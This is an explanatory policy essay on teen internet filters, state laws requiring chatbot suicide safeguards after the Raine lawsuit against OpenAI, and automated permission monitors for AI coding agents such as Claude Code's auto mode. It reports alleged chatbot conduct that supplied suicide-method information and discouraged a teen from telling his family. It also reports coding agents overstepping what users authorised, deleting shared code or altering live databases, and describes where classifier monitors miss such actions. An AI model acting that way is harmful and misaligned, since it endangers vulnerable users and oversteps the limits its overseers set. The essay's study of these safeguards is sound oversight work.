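A filter that blocks 87% of pornographic pages may not stop a teenager who is looking for them. If a search returns 10 such pages and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 75%, or 61% at the strictest setting. The teenager can also search again or use a friend's phone. A filter's block rate on test pages may therefore be a poor measure of how well it works in daily life.

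Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute measured this more directly. Their first study, *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), used interviews with 515 British adolescents aged 12 to 15 and their parents. Adolescents whose parents used their internet provider's filter were no less likely than other adolescents to report unpleasant experiences online, including bullying, scary videos and uncomfortable sexual content. But only 2% of the sample, about 10 adolescents, reported uncomfortable sexual content. With so few cases, the study had little chance of detecting a reduction in exposure to such content, which is the main benefit filters are meant to provide.

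The second study, *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), is more informative. Przybylski and Nash first analysed a 2010 survey of 13,176 parents and children in the European Union and Turkey. In homes without filters, 23% of the children had seen sexual images online in the past year, compared with 16% in homes with filters. On these figures, about 15 households would have to use a filter to keep one child from seeing any. The researchers had decided that filters would be worthwhile only if this number was below 10.

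Even this modest benefit may be an overestimate, because the published comparison doesn't adjust for age. About 29% of parents of 11-year-olds had a filter, compared with 15% of parents of 16-year-olds, and the older children were almost five times as likely to have seen sexual images. If filters had no effect and each age group were the same size, this pattern alone would produce a gap of about three percentage points between children with and without filters.

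Przybylski and Nash then surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds, after registering their analysis plan. This time 39% had seen sexual images in the past six months, whether or not their parents used filters. In homes with filters, 14% of adolescents had seen violent pornography, compared with 7% in homes without them. Filters seem unlikely to have caused this difference. Some parents may have installed one after finding out what their child was watching.

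Przybylski and Nash overstate the British result when they call it "conclusive". With a sample of this size, filters could have cut exposure by up to about six percentage points without the survey detecting it. The survey also counted any exposure, so a child who saw two images instead of 50 thanks to a filter would be counted the same as a child who saw all 50. And it covered all nudity, including nudity in films and health information that a filter isn't supposed to block. The results are good evidence that home filters rarely keep a teenager from ever seeing sexual images, but weaker evidence that they make no difference to how many a teenager sees.

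Stevens's worry about false security suggests another explanation, which is that parents with filters supervise their children less. Neither Oxford study tested this. If it happened, its effect is already in their results, as with crash statistics. But relaxed supervision probably can't explain the British result by itself. By the harm formula, a filter that really stopped 87% of exposure would lose its whole benefit only if children's attempts to see such material, or their accidental encounters with it, rose by about 670%. It is more likely that much of what they saw never passed through the filter. (In the 2017 study, 24% of parents didn't know whether they had a filter, and they can hardly have relaxed because of it.)

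The Act's filters have the same gap. *Adolescent Pornography Use and Dating Violence* reports that 10% of one sample of young people had watched pornography in a public high school, in a state whose law required schools and libraries to use filters. Some state laws cover only the school's computers, not pupils' phones. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, still lists devices without a filter among the main weaknesses of filtering, along with children's ability to disable it. It also says that filters don't catch obscene material consistently, even with advances in artificial intelligence. Better image recognition could reduce those misses, but only on devices that have a filter.

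## Suicide and self-harm safeguards in chatbots

Unlike an internet filter, which blocks or shows pages that other people wrote, a chatbot writes its own replies. A company that wants to protect a suicidal user therefore has to control those replies as well as notice the danger. By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws requiring companies to have a procedure for doing so. It is too early to tell whether these laws reduce self-harm.

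### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, offered to draft a suicide note and discouraged him from letting his family see the danger he was in. They blame design choices, including a memory that kept personal details from earlier conversations and a tendency to affirm whatever he wrote.

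OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

Much of what both sides say could be true. The Raines themselves allege that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to answers that also contained dangerous information, and such resources do little good if the rest of the answer undermines them.

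Detection doesn't seem to have been the main problem either. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, reports in its *Litigation Case Study* that self-harm flags on Adam's account increased tenfold while the chatbot continued the conversation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* also reports the family's claim that OpenAI had the technology to stop dangerous conversations and used it to block requests for copyrighted material. If these accounts are right, OpenAI's software detected the danger but did not respond effectively.

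The case also involves the distinction between causing a death and failing to prevent one. If OpenAI's safeguards merely failed to help Adam, the company could compare them to an airbag that didn't inflate. But his parents claim that ChatGPT itself pushed him towards suicide. If they are right, the safeguards failed to contain a danger the company had created.

Similar lawsuits followed, and in early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 against OpenAI (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The number had reached 33 by December. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would protect the company from the strict rules on defective products. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits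 Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI responded to the states that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its protections for teenagers (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Although no safeguard is perfect, a better one may have been available, as it was with the first passenger airbags.

### What the twelve states require

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws. Those of New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

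| Duty | States | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to AI | All twelve | Some states require repeated notices in long conversations |
| Detect signs of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help | All twelve | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require further steps if the signs are severe or keep recurring |
| Give minors extra protection | All except New York and Rhode Island | Most apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor |
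| Estimate users' ages | Colorado and Georgia | Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk of sexual content |

(The table predates California's second law, which also requires companies to deal with age.)

Most of these laws apply to any chatbot that seems human and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. That includes apps sold as artificial friends and may include general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT. Five states go further and cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation.

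Laws usually require a company to have a crisis procedure before it can offer a chatbot. Oregon's requirement is the most demanding. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral, the company must intervene further, based on clinical best practice. This addresses the problem alleged in the Raine case better than a law that lets the company respond with another phone number.

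More laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026.

### California's two laws

California's first law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a company from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The requirement covers adults as well as children, and the company must publish the details of its protocol.

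If a company knows a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires it to disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the crisis protocol for everyone but replaces the rules for minors with much longer ones. Companies that allow children to use their chatbots must:

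- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take steps to reduce them
- refer a child to a crisis service when there is a risk of suicide or self-harm
- turn off notifications and memory of past conversations by default, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent changes these settings
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from confiding in an adult, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

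If a company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line such as 988, or do both. It can't choose the parental alert if that would put the child at risk of serious harm. A company can comply without telling the parents, even if it believes that their child may be about to die. It must tell them, if practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

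The two laws take effect in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243's crisis protocol and its protections for known minors begin |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 1119's rule on users' ages begins, and SB 243's protections for known minors end |
| 1 July 2027 | SB 1119's main protections for children begin, as do annual reports under SB 243 |
| 1 January 2028 | Companies must have tested whether children and parents can find and use the safety features |
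| 1 January 2029 | Existing chatbots must have had their first independent audit |

The dates seem to leave a gap from January to July 2027, after the duty to remind known minors to take breaks ends and before the new limits on their chatbot use begin. SB 243's crisis protocol continues throughout, so the gap doesn't affect referrals.

SB 1119 also sets no standard for how well the safeguards must work. A chatbot company needs only a protocol and "reasonable measures", with no maximum miss rate, whereas the federal rule on automatic braking specifies the speeds at which a car must avoid a collision. Auditors will have to describe how the company tested its safeguards, which may expose very poor ones. But any full report the attorney general receives is confidential, and the public gets only a summary. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

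Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue. For a large company, lawsuits over deaths may be a bigger incentive than the fines.

### How the safeguards work

The first layer is the model's training. Developers show the model examples of good replies, or reward it for producing them, so that it tends to respond kindly to a distressed user, withhold information about methods and suggest talking to someone. The model can still give a bad answer after this training.

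A second program, called a classifier, can separately give each message or conversation a risk score and flag any score above a threshold. Reading the whole conversation helps because a usually harmless question, such as how to schedule a post for next week, is alarming from someone who has just written about dying. The two layers add less protection than they seem to if both miss the same indirect language.

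The company then has to decide what a flag does. It might show a hotline number, switch to a more cautious model, send the conversation to a human reviewer or end it. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* proposes that federal law require "pause-and-direct" protocols for questions about self-harm.

Protections for children also depend on knowing who is a child. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that another California law will make operating systems ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, then pass an age bracket to each app. This won't always work when someone opens the chatbot in a web browser. For those users, draft state regulations would allow age estimates from a face scan, checks of government identification, and cryptographic methods that confirm a person's age without revealing anything else. The regulations would not accept a ticked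 box as proof that a user is 18.

Parents receive an alert only if the company recognises the user as a child, the parent has linked an account, and the classifier detects the danger. A teenager who uses a friend's account doesn't get this protection, just as a school filter doesn't protect a pupil on a phone.

### What tests have found

In a test published in 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times per chatbot. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. None of the chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. Between those extremes, the chatbots didn't reliably distinguish higher risks from lower ones.

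The models are now out of date, and the test used single questions, whereas a suicidal person may talk to a chatbot for months, as Adam did. On the day his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

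In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated model gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. It also estimated that the model was over 95% reliable in long conversations. These numbers are useful, but OpenAI designed the test and decided what counted as a good response. The results also measure efficacy under test conditions, because nobody in the test was deciding whether to call a hotline or trust the chatbot.

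Classifiers have had trouble too, as in the moderation test that Saha and colleagues cite, though it covered other dangers besides suicide.

To address the problem of long conversations, SB 1119 allows companies to offer memory by default to users aged 16 or 17 only if the companies have effective controls against the "degradation" of their safety measures. These controls may include limits on the length of a conversation. The one-hour limit may also help prevent degradation, although a teenager can come back after a break, and nobody has shown that an hour is short enough.

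### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 are at risk of suicide, and a classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These rates are illustrative, although the 1,500 matches OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
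|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, about 12%, are correct. The classifier flags 90% of people at risk and only 1% of everyone else, but the second group is so much larger that it accounts for most of the flags. Spending five minutes reviewing each flag would take about 945 hours.

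The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. Showing someone a hotline number takes a few seconds of their time and may irritate them. Alerting a parent can lose a teenager's trust, or reveal something private to a parent who reacts badly. Sending the police to someone's door could be dangerous. If the safeguard misses someone at risk, that person could die, though not everyone at risk would have attempted suicide, and not every attempt could have been prevented.

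So the same threshold shouldn't trigger every response. A company could show the hotline number to all 11,335 people flagged and run a stricter check before alerting anyone else. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the correct flags and removes 90% of the false ones. That leaves 1,215 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 55% of alerts would be correct. But the company would send no alert for 285 people at risk, compared with 150 if every flag triggered one. SB 1119 has roughly this structure, with referrals for children at risk and stronger measures when the danger is credible and imminent.

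A safeguard's benefit also depends on how well it helps the people it detects, which its detection rate doesn't measure. Suppose the response prevents harm for one in ten of the people the classifier correctly flags. If everyone at risk faces the same danger, a safeguard that detects 90% of them would prevent only 9% of harm. Under the harm formula, a 10% rise in risk-taking would cancel that benefit. Such a rise could happen if parents paid less attention or people confided in the chatbot instead of seeing a doctor. If the response worked half the time, the safeguard would prevent 45% of harm, and risk-taking would have to rise by about 82% to cancel the benefit.

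### Do the laws reduce harm?

There is no good evidence yet on the effects of these laws. Nine of the twelve had not taken effect by September 2026, and neither had the main parts of SB 1119. Companies have changed their products, but their reasons are hard to separate. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it already faced dozens of lawsuits and a California bill close to passing.

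From July 2027, California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued in the previous year. These first official data will not settle the matter, because the number could rise if more users were in distress, if the classifier became more sensitive or if it raised more false alarms. In the example above, if every flag led to a referral, a company would report 11,335 referrals, almost 10,000 of them to people who were not at risk. Such a count would also have included the hundred or more times that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help.

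The reporting section of California's SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", although Tobey and colleagues suggest that only Hawaii has this wording. Measuring how many users have suicidal thoughts does not show what happened to them afterwards.

Researchers could try to compare states before and after their laws took effect, as Cohen and Einav did with seat belts. But a seat-belt law changes behaviour mainly in one state, whereas a chatbot company may change its product everywhere at once. Suicide is also rare and has many causes, so a real improvement might not show up in one state's death rate. A better study would follow users who received different versions of a safeguard and ask whether they contacted a crisis line, confided in someone or hurt themselves. Only the companies could easily run it, and neither California law requires them to.

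Evidence of overreliance is also lacking. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in April 2026 after using ChatGPT. Habib, who is also suing OpenAI, recalled that the family had felt their son was "totally safe", according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). But the family seems to have trusted ChatGPT in general rather than any particular safeguard, and one case can't show how common such trust is.

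Parental controls could make this trust more common. A parent who has linked accounts and received no alert may conclude that nothing is wrong, even though the system fails to flag 10% of the children at risk and parents never receive an alert about some of those it does flag. SB 1119 requires companies to actively promote parental controls and to test whether parents can find and use them. It doesn't require them to test whether parents understand what the controls will miss, though adding this test would cost little.

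### Objections to the laws

Some critics object that protecting children means collecting data about everyone. A company has to learn users' ages to treat minors differently, and it has to scan private conversations to detect suicidal thoughts. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, argued that there is no way to verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive", according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*.

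Getting age brackets from an operating system is less intrusive than uploading a passport to every app. SB 1119 also lets a company skip age checks if it gives every user the protections for children, but adults would then face the two-hour daily limit until the company knew they were adults, so most large companies will probably check ages. The objection to scanning conversations is harder to answer, since detection is impossible without scanning, but the loss of privacy is much smaller if the only result is a hotline number on the user's own screen.

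Overblocking is another concern, as it was with library filters. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, and called for protections that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether", according to a California Legislature analysis. Connecticut has since gone further than most states by forbidding anyone to offer minors a companion chatbot that is reasonably foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. Taken literally, that could rule out almost any chatbot, because even a very good one will sometimes fail. SB 1119's "reasonable measures" standard avoids this problem, and the law explicitly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

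A company can also avoid most of SB 1119 by excluding children. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not have to abide by the bill because it doesn't admit users under 18. Under the final text, however, such a company still has to check ages and publish how it does so. Excluding children protects them from that company's chatbot but also deprives them of its benefits, and some may switch to a worse one.

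Safeguards could also deprive some people of the comfort they find in chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) accepts that companion chatbots can offer "support and comfort" as well as cause harm. If a company fears lawsuits, its safest policy may be to end any conversation that mentions suicide. Someone who isn't ready to call a hotline would lose the one place where they had been willing to talk about it, and might learn not to mention it next time. Neither California law requires a company to end the conversation, but the families suing OpenAI complain that ChatGPT didn't. A reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to keep talking while refusing dangerous requests and repeatedly encouraging the person to contact someone, though this becomes difficult in a long conversation.

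Other critics think the laws are too weak. Transformer examined bills in six states in March 2026 and found that five exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have let Google and Meta avoid the rules for some popular products. Under the most restrictive bills, only the attorney general could enforce the rules, and some bills applied their rules for children only if the company clearly knew the user's age. Lawmakers, like parents, can rely too much on safeguards. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance warned that legislators would "feel like they did their job" while children remained unprotected.

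Some of those weaknesses have since been fixed. Colorado now requires companies to estimate ages, and SB 1119 lets injured children sue. But companies still help write the rules. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to exempt some of their key products. OpenAI opposed state AI laws in 2025, then helped negotiate SB 1119 and publicly supported it. Its support could mean that the law is weak, or that OpenAI, which faces dozens of lawsuits, would rather have clear rules that also bind its competitors.

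The courts may also limit what states can require. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) notes that First Amendment challenges have defeated many state laws on children's online safety. It also describes a federal bill that would require "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots. The Supreme Court upheld library filters partly because Congress was only attaching a condition to its own subsidy. States that regulate private chatbot companies directly can't use that defence, although they can point out that adults who prove their age avoid the limits on children.

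## Automated monitors for AI coding agents

An AI coding agent writes software and runs commands on a computer, so a single mistake can delete a company's database. Until recently, the usual safeguard was to ask the user to approve each risky action. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic made an automated check the default for many users of its agent, Claude Code. In Anthropic's own test, the automated check had caught 89% of dangerous commands, while people had caught 14%.

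### How auto mode works

Claude Code used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and some turned off the checks altogether. At Anthropic itself, the agent had once misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another time it had tried to alter a live database.

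Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a monitoring layer. The agent can read files without a check, and can edit files inside the project because the user can undo those edits. A second AI model, called the classifier, checks most other actions and can block them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic found that including these made the classifier worse at recognising when an agent had overstepped.

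The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before making the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on real and artificial examples:

| Error | Test cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action | 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
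| Missed an agent overstepping | 52 real actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed a data leak | 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually tries a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session it has to stop and ask the user. False alarms would reach the 20-block limit after about 235 harmless actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

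The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, which leaves out any overstepping that nobody noticed. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

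### What the testers missed

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were under evaluation, but not why. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The classifier then judged the same commands.

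| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests after approving many. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. But fatigue during the session explains little of the gap. If testers had caught 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands, still far fewer than 937. Most testers must have approved requests out of habit from the start or not recognised the danger.

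The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have read less carefully than someone working on their employer's database. The study came from the company that sells the classifier.

Even so, many real users don't seem to be careful. Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users also now approve 97% of requests, but this is weaker evidence, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 3% of requests were bad. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness rather than a settled preference, so software shouldn't treat it as permanent consent.

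*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

Part of the problem is that the requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. The paper found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents, usually because the user had let the agent act without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in current products show only the raw command on a single line. People seem more willing to object when they understand what they're approving.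 Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons other than safety.

People also did much better in an experiment with clearer approval requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. The actions were simpler than shell commands and the approval requests described them in plain language, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. But it suggests that the 13.6% catch rate applies to one kind of request, and that a better design could raise it.

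### Unclear permission

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study were obvious, which probably helped the classifier. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested harder cases. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't mention that some of the files belong to a colleague, and the agent tries to delete those too.

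Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised (54%). The checkers in two rival agents, Qwen Code and Codex, approved 80% and 93%. Claude Code's checker also wrongly blocked 37% of the authorised actions in these tasks. It was inconsistent too, approving 10 and then 16 of the same 24 actions when the researchers submitted them twice more.

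Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) made the tasks ambiguous on purpose for *Measuring the Permission Gate*, so these miss rates don't apply to ordinary work. For 132 of the three agents' 143 unauthorised actions, neither the user's request nor the results of earlier commands contained the rule that the action broke. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of those actions, and false alarms also fell. Using a more capable model as the checker did not reliably help.

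The agents themselves improved even more. In 384 new runs with the rules stated, no agent attempted an unauthorised action. Clear instructions therefore worked better than any of the monitors. However, the researchers took the rules from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will forget some.

These cases are also the best argument for keeping a person involved. The user may know that the colleague still needs those files, while the classifier's answer is only a guess. Anthropic's experiment couldn't measure this advantage because the testers weren't working on their own projects. Yang and colleagues didn't test people, so neither study shows whether users or classifiers are more accurate when permission is unclear.

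### Comparing harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

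This comparison reflects real behaviour, so it comes closer to measuring effectiveness than the experiment does. But auto mode was optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have differed from those who didn't, or used it for different work. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users followed that advice, manual sessions would include more of the work where serious harm is possible, and auto mode would look safer than it is.

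Grading only flagged sessions could also make auto mode look safer than it is. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode contain serious harm, but the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions. The rates would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented nothing. Anthropic didn't publish the number of flagged sessions or the share of all sessions that it flagged, so we can't rule this out. On the other hand, auto mode sessions may be longer, which would give each one more chances to go wrong and make auto mode look worse than it is.

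### Could longer unattended runs cancel the benefit?

In the experiment, the classifier cut the number of missed dangerous commands from 910 to 116, or by 87%. People would therefore have to expose themselves to about 7.8 times as many dangerous commands (910/116) before auto mode did as much harm as manual approval. This assumes that the commands the classifier misses are no more harmful than the ones people miss.

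The threshold depends heavily on how carefully the user checked commands before using auto mode. Someone who catches 59.6% of dangerous commands, as people in Yan's study did, would miss about 425 of the 1,053, and a 3.7-fold increase would cancel the benefit. Someone who catches more than 89% is safer without auto mode. Anthropic concedes that for people who carefully check every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

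Auto mode seems to lead people to use agents more. Its users on team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more proposed code changes, according to Anthropic. If dangerous commands rose by the same amount, auto mode would miss 145 instead of 116, still far below 910. Claude also works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode, according to an Anthropic figure reported by Hyrax, a software blog. Removing most permission requests would lengthen that time even if the agent did exactly the same work, so the figure doesn't mean that people face nine times the danger.

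Longer runs could still make each mistake worse. If an agent starts deleting the wrong files at 2 a.m., nobody may notice until morning. People who trust the monitor may also give the agent access to more important systems or stop reading the code it produces, much as drivers look away from the road when partial automation is on. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom often reported looking less closely at what they approved and showed no sign of using more safeguards to compensate, though the survey can't show that freedom caused the inattention. They also cite usage records in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often, so some people may be watching differently.

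Researchers trying to detect compensation would need to count serious unintended harm per developer per month, because a rate per command, like deaths per mile, does not reflect growth in use. They would also need to know how much people used the agent, what systems they let it reach and whether they still reviewed the finished code. Anthropic is well placed to collect most of this information. It changed the default on 14 August for individual and team plans but planned to wait longer for large companies, so it could compare accounts before and after each change. Randomly delaying the change for some accounts would have given better evidence.

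Any such study should separate people who used to approve actions by hand from those who had turned the checks off. Auto mode protects the second group unless they start taking much more risk. The first group gives up its own review, and may be worse off if that review was careful.

### Why adding a person helps so little

In Anthropic's experiment, adding a person to the classifier would have caught only six more commands. The classifier caught 937 by itself, and the two together would have caught 943 if either could block a command.

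*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) shows why people expect a bigger gain. If a person notices 80% of hazards, an AI system notices 70%, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 6% (20% of 30%), so together they catch 94%. Even a tired person who notices 50% would raise the total from 70% to 85%.

The same calculation for Anthropic's experiment predicts a total of 953, or 16 more than the classifier alone. The gain would have been small even if the mistakes had been independent, because the testers caught so little. But the mistakes also overlapped. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed. Radpour acknowledges that shared mistakes are the most dangerous case, especially when people defer to the machine.

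The real gain might be smaller still, because the testers didn't know about the classifier. Someone who did might assume it had already dealt with anything dangerous. This tendency to trust a machine's output too readily is called automation bias.

The benefit also depends on who has the final say. The total of 943 applies only if either the person or the classifier can stop a command. If the person could overrule the classifier's blocks and decided as the testers did, only 137 commands would stay blocked. A warning might make people more careful, but perhaps not careful enough. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user, including all seven that went too far. People still approved those seven 46% of the time. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by not letting users override some blocks within auto mode. For instance, if the classifier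 flags a command as sending secrets outside the company, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### What Article 14 requires

The best-known law on human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It doesn't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this postponement the most consequential change in the regulation. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

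Article 14 probably won't cover most coding agents even then. Writing software is not one of the sensitive areas, and under the new regulation, a system that only automates work or adds convenience isn't a safety component. Article 14 might cover an agent that helped control a power grid. But it is a likely model for other laws, so whether its approach would work for coding agents still matters.

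The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy, so Article 14 doesn't always require someone to approve each action. An automated monitor could help people meet the requirement, but it couldn't replace them.

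Article 14 also requires that the people in charge be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The evidence suggests that awareness isn't enough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Knowing about problems probably didn't make people careless, since heavy users may simply hear about more of them, but it doesn't seem to have made them careful either. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the law concentrates on the companies that supply AI systems and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. With coding agents, for example, the number of requests people receive and whether they can understand them probably matter more than a warning about automation bias.

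Article 14 usually requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people by their faces or other biometric data. A second reviewer would not make manual approval of commands reliable. If each reviewer caught 13.6% and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25%.

### Human review, automated monitoring or both?

A law requiring a person to approve every command would probably do little good. Assuming 50 requests per session, testers in Anthropic's experiment answered nearly 8,800 requests for each of the six dangerous commands that only they caught. At five seconds per request, that is about 12 hours, which might be worthwhile if the command would have destroyed a company's data. But every session in the experiment contained a dangerous command. If only one real session in 100 did, catching each additional command would take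 about 1,200 hours, and people would presumably be even less alert.

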